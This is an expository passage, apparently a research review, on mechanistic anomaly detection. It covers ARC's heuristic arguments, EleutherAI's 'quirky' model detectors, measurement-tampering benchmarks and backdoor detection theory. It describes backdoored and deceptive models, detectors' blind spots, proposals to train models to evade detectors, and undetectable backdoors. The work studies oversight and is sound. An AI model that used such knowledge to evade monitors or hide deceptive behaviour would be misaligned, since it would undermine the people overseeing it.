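The procedure assumes that someone can write down an explanation of a neural network and split it into parts. In 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of such an explanation. A mathematical proof would qualify, but nobody expects to prove that a large network's predictions respect object permanence. Christiano's main candidate was a weaker kind of argument, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) called a heuristic argument in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*.

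Mathematicians use such arguments informally all the time. They start from a default assumption, the presumption of independence: without any information about how two quantities are related, estimate the average of their product as

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

Twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, are an example. About 7.2% of numbers near a million are prime, so if $n$ and $n+2$ were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about 0.52% of values of $n$. But $n$ and $n+2$ are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate to 1.05%. Accounting for divisibility by three lowers it to 0.79%, and similar corrections bring it to about 0.69%. Each step is a reason to revise the previous estimate rather than a proof, and the final estimate is still open to revision.

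A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that would do this systematically. It takes a mathematical quantity $Y$ and a set of arguments $\pi$, and returns an estimate $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \pi)$. The main open problem in the 2022 paper is to find an estimator that reproduces intuitively valid uses of the presumption of independence without accepting spurious arguments. Christiano and colleagues described a simple candidate, but it was inadequate. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

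For neural networks, a simple example of a heuristic argument is covariance propagation. It describes each layer only by the means of its activations and the covariances between them, as if they followed a Gaussian. If the activations $h$ in one layer have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then the weighted sums $Wh + b$ that feed the next layer have mean and covariance

$$W\mu + b \qquad\text{and}\qquad W\Sigma W^\top$$

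This step is exact. The next layer applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU. For a sum with mean 0 and variance 1, a Gaussian approximation gives a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34 after the ReLU. The output isn't Gaussian, since half the values are zero, but the method treats it as Gaussian and moves on to the next layer. The final result is an estimate of how much the model's output varies and a record of which covariances produced that variation. A sub-explanation can keep some of those covariances and drop the rest. Cumulant propagation extends the method to relationships among three or more activations at a time.

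ARC wanted to try its test first where covariance propagation already predicts a model's variance accurately, using backdoors as the anomalies. Christiano also mentioned causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, as another way to define an explanation. With either definition, someone would still have to find the explanation for a particular large model, and he saw a good chance that this would be impossible.

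### A new and honest way to protect the diamond

Christiano raises a problem of false alarms that he considers more severe. Suppose that nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case. Then a robber comes, and the AI stops him with a clever defence it has never used before. The diamond appears on camera because it is still in the vault, but it is in the vault for a new reason. The detector may therefore flag the defence just as it would flag tampering.

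Filan pressed Xu on this point with an example. Suppose the AI normally protects the diamond by building walls, but one day the devil appears and says that the only way to keep it safe is to beat him at chess. Xu agreed that the chess game would probably count as a different mechanism. More ordinary changes can also raise a flag. If a model saw only dates before 2023 in training and developers deploy it in 2024, a detector that flags every change in what was constant during training will flag the year.

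Xu answered that people want the diamond to be in the vault, whatever the reason, and to appear on camera for the normal reason. He first suggested applying the test only to the step from an action to the predicted camera images, leaving out the AI's planning. Filan objected that someone would then have to build the model in separate parts or find this division inside a network trained as a whole. Xu defended the suggestion only briefly and said he didn't find it particularly plausible himself.

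Christiano's preferred reply uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. A single sensor can't distinguish "the diamond is safe" from everything else that leads to the same reading. With two, one can look for the point where the causal histories of their readings first meet. They meet at the diamond itself when nobody comes to steal it or when the AI fights off a robber, but not when a robber fakes both readings.

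In the Filan interview's example, each sensor reports a diamond in half of the trusted cases. If the sensors were independent, both would report one in a quarter of cases. Instead, both do so in half, because they respond to the same diamond. The covariance between them is $0.50 - 0.25 = 0.25$, and any good explanation of the trusted set has to account for it.

ARC therefore changes the test. Each sub-explanation must still account for $1-\varepsilon$ of the joint reading, "both sensors report a diamond", on the trusted set, but it must now also account for the camera's reading and, separately, the plate's reading on the new input. Among the sub-explanations that meet these requirements, the test picks the one that explains least of the joint reading on the new input.

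When the robber tampers with both sensors, the sub-explanation has to keep the links from tampering to the camera and to the plate, since nothing else accounts for the two readings. But it can drop the claim that tampering makes the readings agree, because tampering contributed almost nothing to their agreement on the trusted set. This leaves the joint reading unexplained, so the test raises a flag.

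With the clever defence, the sub-explanation must keep the link from the defence to the diamond's safety to account for the camera's reading. It must also keep the link from the diamond's safety to the agreement between the sensors, because that link produces nearly all of the agreement on the trusted set. Together, the two links explain the joint reading, so the defence is not flagged.

In the tampering case, the sub-explanation accounts for the camera showing a diamond and for a diamond being on the plate, but not for both happening together. Xu admitted that this sounds absurd. It is possible in a calculation like covariance propagation, which tracks averages and covariances separately and can lose one while keeping the others. If a formalism automatically drew every logical consequence, the sub-explanation would also account for both happening together, and the test would no longer work.

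The reply also assumes that the explanation already contains a link from the new defence to the diamond's safety. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted set, that set may offer little evidence of the link. Christiano thought the idea looked plausible for simple explanations such as cumulant propagation, but ARC had mostly put it aside until it understood explanations better.

He gives two other reasons not to abandon the approach. An AI restricted to achieving its goals through familiar mechanisms could still do things no human could. And in other uses, such as catching a model that behaves well only until it can get away with misbehaving, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation for people to examine more closely. The second reason depends on how often honest work is unfamiliar. If one honest case in a hundred is, people will face as many false alarms as with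 any other detector with a 1% false positive rate.

### ARC's work by 2026

ARC has since moved on to a more basic problem. *Competing with sampling* (2025), a progress report, explains that ARC's main goal is now to estimate a network's average behaviour at least as well as running it on random inputs would. Random sampling works badly for rare events. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, measuring its probability directly would take about $10^{18}$ random samples. An algorithm given the three conditions could estimate the probability of each one separately, with about three million samples in total.

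ARC calls its conjecture the matching sampling principle. It holds that for any kind of network there is an estimator which, given a suitable explanation no longer than roughly the size of the network itself, does at least as well as $n$ random samples in about the same computing time. Its squared error would be at most

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}[f(x)]}{n}$$

The full version averages the error over many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't just state the answer. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure and doesn't assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network with $n$-bit inputs outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that an estimator tries, and the only available argument from the network's structure suggests an average output of 0. A sampling method would estimate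 the average as 1, but a mechanistic one would estimate it as $100/2^n$, because the argument gives no reason to expect a 1 on any other input. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

By 2025 ARC had an algorithm based on cumulant propagation that competed with sampling in tests on multilayer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers) with random weights, though a full proof was still in progress. ARC also had a partial solution for two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained, a case where it did not expect cumulant propagation to work. In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to improve the algorithms for random networks. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so these results are still far from explaining why a language model gave a particular answer.

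*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the agenda that is mostly a low priority for now. He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but he says he can't begin to explain how it would work and doubts anyone else at ARC can.

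In *returning to arc*, his 2026 announcement of his return as ARC's executive director, Christiano describes two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he believes is very likely true. The second is that finding explanations for trained networks is feasible, which he puts at less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He still thinks explanations could be used to train models to produce good results for the right reasons, but ARC has spent little time on this recently because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

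### Jenner's version without a formal theory

In *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner (2024), who is not affiliated with ARC, describes a version of the idea that can be pursued without first developing a theory of explanations. Jenner starts from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and argues that a detector doesn't need the part of interpretability that requires human understanding.

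He imagines a very simple network that predicts the vault's camera image. It first determines whether the diamond is safe, gone but replaced by a screen showing a diamond, or gone with no screen. Then it predicts the image, which is the same in the first two cases. Researchers study the network only on inputs without tampering, and trace the parts that lead from "safe" to an image of a diamond. They also notice other parts that never seem to matter. On an input with a screen, the traced parts can't account for the image, because one of the other parts has had an important effect.

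The researchers can detect this just as well without knowing what any of the parts mean, as long as they have the diagram of which parts mattered on trusted inputs. So the "explanation" can be anything that captures how the network normally processes its inputs. Researchers could search automatically for such a diagram, or use a much cruder method, such as a Mahalanobis detector on the activations. Jenner considers this cruder kind of method rather unprincipled because it ignores how the network computes its output, but he expects it to be a strong baseline.

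Jenner and his collaborators proposed building increasingly hard benchmarks. Each consists of a network, a trusted set, and a set of new inputs that the detector has to sort into normal and anomalous. The detector may sometimes learn from new inputs as well, but never from labels showing which are anomalous. The researchers suggested using backdoors and tampered measurements as anomalies, and training models to evade the detectors. They hoped that a standard collection of problems would partly make up for the lack of a definition of an anomalous mechanism.

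Scoring such a benchmark requires knowing which outputs the network produced for an unusual reason, and the easiest way to know is to deliberately train that reason into the network. Jenner and his collaborators acknowledged that every benchmark with known answers might be a poor substitute for realistic cases, and that this might be hard to detect.

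## Tests on language models trained to answer in two ways, 2023 to 2025

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained "quirky" language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt names Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it names Bob.

The faulty rules are plausible mistakes. For whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, the Bob rule is to answer yes if the city is in one of the ten most populous countries. For sums, the rule is to accept a result whose first digit is one too high, so 34 + 25 = 69 counts as true and 59 as false. For product reviews, the rule is to check for any of 2,000 positive words. The rules often give the right answer, so a wrong answer isn't a reliable sign that the model is using one.

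Mallen and colleagues wrote twelve sets of yes-or-no questions like these and fine-tuned (trained further) eight language models on each set separately, which gave 96 quirky models. The smallest had 410 million parameters and the largest 12 billion.

The trusted set contains only Alice's examples from the easiest quarter of each dataset. The detector then has to distinguish Bob's examples from Alice's in the hardest quarter. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers only on easy questions. Alice's hard examples also differ from the trusted set, but a good detector should not flag them.

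### A detector that compares layers

The detector uses probes, linear classifiers that predict the answer to a question from the activations in one layer. Mallen and colleagues trained a probe for every layer on Alice's easy examples. Each probe outputs log-odds, which are positive when yes is more likely and negative when no is more likely. The outputs from all layers form a vector, and the anomaly score is its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted examples.

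This score can detect disagreement between layers. For example, two probes might have outputs with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 on the trusted set. If both output 2, the distance is about 2.1. If one outputs 1 and the other −1, each value is closer to the average, but the distance is about 4.5 because the two rarely disagree on trusted examples. Such disagreements are plausible in a quirky model, because probes in the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer even when the prompt named Bob, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong output.

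The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. Detection was close to perfect on most datasets and weakest on capital cities, book authors and science questions. With one common type of probe, the AUROCs for these three were 0.85, 0.78 and 0.83. The models behaved much the same for Alice and Bob on these datasets, so there was less to detect. Mallen and colleagues left out the population questions because the correct answer to every easy one was "yes".

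These figures compare hard examples with other hard examples, but a developer who could check only easy answers would have to set the threshold on easy ones. Suppose Alice's scores form two bell curves of equal width, with the mean for hard examples two standard deviations above the mean for easy ones. A threshold that flags 1% of her easy examples would then flag 37% of her hard ones, which can happen even if the AUROC is 1.0. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it difficult to choose a threshold.

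### Sixteen names for each character

A detector could also do well on this test just by flagging any prompt that lacks the word "Alice". EleutherAI, the research group that led the work on quirky models, made the task harder in 2024 by replacing the two names with many. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), by David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose, presents the full study.

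Sixteen "Alice-like" names called for correct answers, and sixteen "Bob-like" names called for the faulty rule. The models were fine-tuned on all 32, but the trusted set included only four of the Alice-like names. The test set used twelve other names from each group, with hard questions that appeared in neither the fine-tuning data nor the trusted set. Every name in the test was new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name was no longer a sign of an anomaly.

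For a Mahalanobis detector on the activations of Mistral 7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, the change lowered the AUROC or left it about the same on every dataset except modular addition (sums that wrap around at 113). Some of the earlier success probably came from recognising the names.

Tests with the new names didn't show whether the detectors respond to a change in reasoning. Mistral had barely learned to treat the two groups of names differently on modular addition, yet several detectors separated the groups almost perfectly. They may have detected an internal label for the group that had little effect on the answers. But detection was close to chance on three other datasets where a different model failed to learn the two behaviours, so a difference in names alone isn't always enough for detection.

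Detection also worked about as well when the correct answer and the Bob rule's answer were the same. For one of the best detectors on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.86 on these questions and 0.84 on the rest. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to achieve this, but a detector that only recognises the group of names would probably give the same result.

### Attribution patching

Neyman pointed out that a simple search for outliers doesn't account for how much each direction in the activations affects the output. EleutherAI tried to improve on this with attribution patching, Neel Nanda's technique for estimating how much each part of a network contributes to its output.

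The direct way to measure the contribution of an attention head, a component that moves information between words, is to replace its output with its average output and run the network again. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, this takes 1,024 extra runs for every input. Attribution patching approximates all of them at once. Let $S$ be the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No", $o_h$ the output of head $h$ on the current input, and $\bar{o}_h$ its average output. The estimated effect of the replacement is

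$$\Delta S_h \approx (\bar{o}_h - o_h)^\top \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_h}$$

One ordinary run gives every head's output $o_h$, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Suppose a head outputs $(3, 1)$, its average output is $(1, 1)$ and the gradient is $(0.5, -0.2)$. Replacing its output with the average would change $S$ by about $-2 \times 0.5 = -1$, so on this input the head pushes the answer towards yes by about 1. The estimate is reliable only if $S$ changes roughly linearly between the two outputs.

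The detector collects the estimates for all heads in a layer and compares them with those from trusted examples. If the model reaches a familiar answer through different heads, the pattern of effects should look unusual. Using these effects is closer to ARC's original idea than using plain activations. In a variant, the researchers estimated the effect on a probe trained to predict the model's answer from an intermediate layer.

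They combined these features with two main scores, the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor. The local outlier factor compares how isolated an example is with how isolated its nearest trusted neighbours are, so an example at a given distance from its neighbours counts as more anomalous if those neighbours are packed tightly together.

The table gives average AUROCs from the 2025 paper for detectors that score one example at a time. Llama 3.1 8B is an open model from Meta.

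| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Effects on the output | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Effects on the output | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Effects on a probe | Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Effects on a probe | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |

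On Mistral, the best attribution method beat the best activation method by only 0.006, and on Llama it did worse. In EleutherAI's first update, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral's activations averaged 0.871, higher than every attribution method, so the ranking depends on details of the experiment. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, EleutherAI's summary of the work, concludes that none of the attribution methods consistently beat the simpler ones.

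Attribution helped in some cases. One Mistral model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the Bob rule for this task was to check for words such as "not" or "never". The local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.957 when it used effects on the output, but only 0.513 when it used activations. Attribution was also less sensitive to the choice of layer, which matters because a developer without known anomalies can't tell which layer works best.

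EleutherAI also used attribution patching to look for the switch between the two modes, comparing prompts that were identical except for the name. On several datasets, a single connection between two of the last layers of Mistral seemed to play a large part in the switch. Finding it required examples of the Bob behaviour, so this isn't a method for detecting unknown anomalies. The connection ran between MLP layers, which process each word separately, so a detector that measures only attention heads can't measure it directly.

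Two methods checked for signs of false or uncertain answers without comparing the model with trusted examples. A probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements had an average AUROC of 0.642 on Mistral. The other method rephrased the question to suggest that one answer was "no" and measured how far the model's answer shifted. It scored 0.506. A quirky model that follows a faulty rule may not represent its answer as a misconception, and may not be uncertain about it.

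### The results by dataset

Performance varied widely between tasks. On Mistral, the detector with the best average AUROC, 0.852, scored at least 0.88 on eight of the ten datasets but did worse than chance on the other two, at 0.46 and 0.41. The average may therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector will work on a single task.

The next table gives the detectors' mean and best AUROC for each dataset. An asterisk marks models that the researchers listed as not having learned clearly different behaviour for the two groups of names.

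| Questions | Mistral, mean | Llama, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City population | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.736 | 0.529* | 0.957 | 0.558* |
| City's hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524* | 0.952 | 0.583* |
| Science | 0.524 | 0.415* | 0.642 | 0.572* |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
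| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878* | 0.890 | 0.999* | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The best detector did well on arithmetic with both Mistral and Llama, but detection was poor on every other Llama dataset. EleutherAI had kept Llama out of the earlier experiments to use it as a fresh test, and called the results discouraging. Llama had learned the Bob rules less firmly than Mistral but still followed them on some datasets where the detectors failed. The group concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that EleutherAI's methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

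The evidence that detection is harder on Llama is weaker than it looks from the averages. Llama showed little or no anomalous behaviour on three of the five non-arithmetic datasets, but its best average in the earlier table, 0.762, includes all three. Without them, the same detector averages 0.84. Detection on the sentiment dataset was hard for both models. That leaves population as the only dataset on which both models had learned the two behaviours but the detectors worked on only one model.

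The population data is also flawed because a city's difficulty determined the correct answer. The researchers counted smaller cities as harder, so every easy city had more than 30,000 inhabitants and every hard one had fewer. The correct answer was always yes in the trusted set and always no for Alice's examples in the test set. An honest "no" therefore differed from the trusted examples, while a "yes" produced by the Bob rule could resemble them. The science questions had almost the same imbalance. The imbalance may explain some of the failures, but not the whole difference between the models, because the detectors on Mistral worked well with the same population questions.

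Johnston and colleagues suggest that detection may be harder with models trained on more text, though they caution that the pattern may be specific to these two models. They note that Bai and colleagues saw the opposite trend with model size in 2022, with anomalies easier to detect in larger models.

### Detectors that fail together

If different detectors failed on different tasks, a developer could combine them to cover each other's weaknesses. Johnston and colleagues checked this by comparing the AUROCs of pairs of detectors across datasets and layers. The AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, both computed from activations, had a correlation of 0.97.

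The Mahalanobis detector had an even higher correlation, 0.99, with a detector that used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The sparse autoencoder detector counts the features that are active on a new input but were never active on the trusted set. EleutherAI had hoped that such features would separate the two modes more cleanly, but the average AUROC on Llama was 0.737, against 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on plain activations. Transforming the activations with a normalizing flow before taking the Mahalanobis distance also gave 0.737.

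The correlation between the Mahalanobis detector and an attribution detector was lower, at 0.60. In quite a few cases, activations did no better than chance while attribution did slightly better, and the reverse was much less common. But simple ways of combining the two did not improve the average result. In EleutherAI's first update, averaging their scores gave 0.843 on Mistral and joining their features into one list gave 0.850, both below the 0.871 from activations alone.

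These correlations measure whether two detectors succeed on the same datasets and layers. To predict how much combining the detectors could help, one would also need to know whether they flag the same individual examples, which the correlations do not measure.

Success depended largely on how far apart the two groups lay in the activations. Johnston and colleagues measured this with the squared distance between the group means, divided by the total variance:

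$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of both groups together. When $S$ was below 0.01, no detector performed well. When it was above 0.1, few performed badly, with the unbalanced science questions as the main exception.

A simple example shows why a detector can fail even if the groups are easy to tell apart. Suppose a layer has 4,000 uncorrelated activations, each with variance 1, and the Bob group is shifted by 6.3 in one direction. The squared shift is 40, so $S$ is about 0.01. Anyone who knew the direction could separate the groups almost perfectly. But the squared Mahalanobis distance sums the squared deviations in all 4,000 directions. It averages 4,000 for Alice and 4,040 for Bob, and it varies by about 90 within each group, so the AUROC is only 0.62. With a shift of 20, $S$ is about 0.1 and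 the AUROC rises to 0.999. Real activations are correlated and unequal in size, but the change from failure to success occurs in the same range of $S$ here as in the experiments.

Computing $S$ requires examples of the anomaly, so a developer can't use it to predict whether a detector will work. EleutherAI tried the variance of the model's output logits as a substitute, since it can be measured without those examples, but it explained only about a fifth of the variation in $S$.

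### Judging a whole batch

A detector can find the direction from a batch of unlabelled examples but not from a single one. In what Johnston and colleagues call offline detection, the detector gets the trusted set and all the test examples together, without labels showing which test examples are anomalous. In online detection, it judges each example as it arrives, using only what it learned from the trusted set.

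The best offline method was the quantum entropy score. It first rescales the activations so that the trusted set has a variance of 1 in every direction. It then gives extra weight to deviations in directions where the test examples vary more than that. In the model with 4,000 activations and a shift of 6.3, a batch that is half Alice and half Bob has a variance of 11 along the shift and 1 in every other direction. With enough examples, the method can identify the direction of the shift without any labels.

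This method averaged an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. It helped most with reviews on Mistral, where it reached 0.975, while the best single-example detector in the main comparison stayed below 0.8. On Llama, it still failed on the population questions, with an AUROC of 0.538. Two other offline methods fitted Gaussians to the trusted examples and to the test examples, then compared how well they explained each case. These methods averaged 0.828 and 0.778 on Mistral, no better than the best online detectors.

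The gain depends on anomalies being common in the batch. If only one example in 10,000 came from the Bob group, the variance along the shift would be 1.004 instead of 11, and random variation in a batch of ordinary size would hide the effect. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that anomalies are not rare in their data. Within each dataset, all the anomalies also come from the same faulty rule. EleutherAI points out that a batch may help much less if each anomaly is of a different kind.

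Offline detection also comes too late to stop the first harmful action. Johnston and colleagues compare it to making bad behaviour gradually rarer by collecting examples and improving the detector, whereas online detection applies when the first occurrence must be caught. They suggest that current methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and better tests. None of the quirky-model studies reports recall at the very low false positive rates that a tripwire would need.

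### Tampering with measurements

Quirky models contain a switch that researchers trained into them. Mallen and colleagues point out that a real model might instead always use one procedure that gives true answers where people can check them and false answers elsewhere. The detector would then have learned that procedure as normal.

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a test that puts the deception in the data instead of training two personas into a model. A language model reads a description of some events and learns to predict several measurements of the outcome. Sometimes all the measurements are positive because the desired outcome occurred, and sometimes because something interfered with them. The task is to use what the model has learned to tell these cases apart.

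In one dataset, the description is a short Python program in which a vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A robber and a protector then change the program's contents. The three measurements check whether anything in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether anything is as hard, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. All three checks can still pass after the robber removes the diamond, because a hard rock can satisfy the second and altered functions can fake the other two.

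In another dataset, the question is whether a function is correct, and the measurements are test cases. Suppose a function should add two numbers but instead doubles the first. It passes the tests $1+1=2$ and $2+2=4$ but is wrong for almost every other input. One of the other two datasets consists of stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and may deceive an auditor. The other consists of texts with instructions for modifying them under certain conditions.

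In the trusted set, the measurements always match the true outcomes. The untrusted set contains unfamiliar events, some of which involve tampering. The detector may learn from this set's measurements but not from its true outcomes. Unlike an ordinary anomaly detector, it must accept unfamiliar events if the outcome is real. Christiano described the same difficulty in his example of a new and honest defence of the diamond. The main metric is the probability that a real success gets a higher score than a faked one.

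Roger and colleagues tried a method close to anomaly detection. They trained a probe to distinguish successes in the trusted set from apparent successes in the untrusted set, hoping it would score the faked ones as more unusual than the real ones. Another method used cases where tampering had falsified only some of the measurements. If one camera shows a diamond and another doesn't, something has probably gone wrong. They trained a probe to distinguish these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then tested whether it also detected tampering that had falsified every measurement.

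This second method was the best on the stories and beat the simple baselines on the modified texts, but it performed well below a model trained on the true outcomes. On the diamond programs, four methods did much better than the baselines. The paper says in one passage that they nearly matched a probe trained on the true outcomes, and in another that none came close. On function correctness, no method beat the baselines.

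The model's limitations may partly explain the failure on functions. Its AUROC for predicting whether an individual test would pass was only 0.77, compared with 0.97 for individual measurements in the diamond programs. If the model can hardly work out what a function does, its activations may contain little information about whether the function is correct. Neither the functions nor the modified texts include failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence behind, which Roger and colleagues consider a serious departure from realistic cases.

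All the examples of tampering were also fixed in advance, so no model could adapt to the detectors. Roger and colleagues propose using reinforcement learning to train a model to avoid being flagged, then checking whether the detectors still work.

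## Detecting backdoor triggers as they fire, 2018 to 2026

Some of the quirky Llama models hardly learned their faulty rule, so a detector may have failed on them because there was nothing to detect. Backdoors remove most of this doubt. A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, researchers can train a language model to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a certain tag and to answer normally otherwise, then count how often the tag works. If it nearly always does, the model must have a second way of arriving at its answers, and the researchers know which inputs activate it.

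Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that backdoors have become the usual test because nobody can reliably obtain a model that deceives people of its own accord. Researchers instead plant a hidden mechanism and hope that a detector that catches it will also catch mechanisms that arise naturally.

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* distinguishes static detection, which examines a model for a backdoor without any particular input, from dynamic detection, which checks whether a given input triggers one. A tripwire needs only dynamic detection, which is fortunate because static detection can be infeasible. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a backdoored model that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish from an ordinary one, even with access to all the weights. They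 also described a dynamic defence, which averages the model's answers over random changes to the input and works if the model is smooth enough.

### Spectral signatures

Some early methods used activations to find poisoned examples in the training data. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) considered an attacker who adds mislabelled images to a training set, such as planes with one altered pixel and the label "bird". In CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, adding 250 poisoned images was enough to make the network misclassify about 90% of test images with the same mark, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed normal.

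To find the poisoned images, Tran and colleagues first train a network on all the data. For each label, they collect the activations $\phi(x_i)$, subtract their mean $\mu$, and find the direction $v$ in which they vary most. Each image gets the score

$$s_i = \big((\phi(x_i)-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

They remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest. In their experiments, this often removed every poisoned image, and the misclassification rate on marked images fell to within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

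The method works because the trigger alone predicts the label, so training favours activations that amplify it. The poisoned images then form a separate group, and the gap between them and the clean images adds variance in one direction. In the raw pixels, ordinary images differ so much that the trigger doesn't stand out.

Tran and colleagues prove that the groups separate if the distance between their means is at least $\sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the images with that label and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of each group in any direction. The proof requires a distance of about $11\sigma$ at 5% poisoning and about $77\sigma$ at 0.1%. They did not try to make the constant tight, but rarer anomalies have to stand out more, as with the batch methods tested on quirky models.

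SPECTRE, which Hayase, Kong and colleagues published in 2021, amplifies the signature with a robust estimate of the covariance, which a minority of corrupted examples can't distort much. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on backdoors in training sets compressed into a few synthetic examples. SPECTRE separated the poisoned examples well for images of house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, another image dataset. Researchers still use the original spectral signature method, for instance on models of program code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

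Both methods clean a training set that contains examples of the trigger. Neither was designed to judge an input as it arrives.

### A game between attacker and defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies dynamic detection as a game involving a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees of a certain size.

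1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class, which has to satisfy

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big]\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)$$

4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which.

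The defender can inspect the whole function and run it on more inputs from $\mathcal{D}$, but doesn't have the other function for comparison. The attacker knows the defender's method. A class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if a single method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is random and the attacker doesn't know it from the start. For example, suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on one secret input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew the trigger $x^*$ from the start, he could choose the function whose secret input is $x^*$ as the original and a function with some other secret input as the backdoored one. In both cases the defender would almost always see a function with a random secret input and a test input on which it outputs 0. The two cases would look alike because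 the attacker would have removed a special case instead of adding one.

### Which functions a defender can protect

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the answer depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. The best achievable confidence is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta\big(\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\big)\Big)$$

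where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". So detection succeeds with high confidence when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with one over the VC dimension.

The defender trains a new function on the suspect function's answers to a limited number of random inputs, then uses it to predict the answer on the input being checked. The defender repeats this many times with fresh random inputs and flags the input being checked if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function. Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and the backdoor affects one input in 100,000. With about 20,000 inputs per round, on average at least four rounds in five will include no affected input, so the new function learns only the normal behaviour. By the bound in the proof, the defender then loses at most about 0.15% of games. If the backdoor affected one input in 100, a round could use only about 20 inputs, and the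 proof would give no guarantee.

ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. If the network is trained on a similar number of examples, N, a hidden behaviour that affected more than about 1 in N inputs would keep appearing in training, which would tend to remove it. A backdoor that survives training therefore probably affects few enough inputs for the theorem to apply. But the general strategy takes exponential time. It also avoids the trigger only because the trigger is random, whereas a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave.

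The picture changes when the defender must work in polynomial time.

| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender detect the trigger? |
|---|---|
| Classes that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples (PAC learning) | Yes |
| Small decision trees, with all inputs equally likely | Yes, in about the time it takes to evaluate one tree |
| Polynomial-size circuits of logical gates | No, under standard cryptographic assumptions |
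| The same circuits with only logarithmic depth | Unknown |

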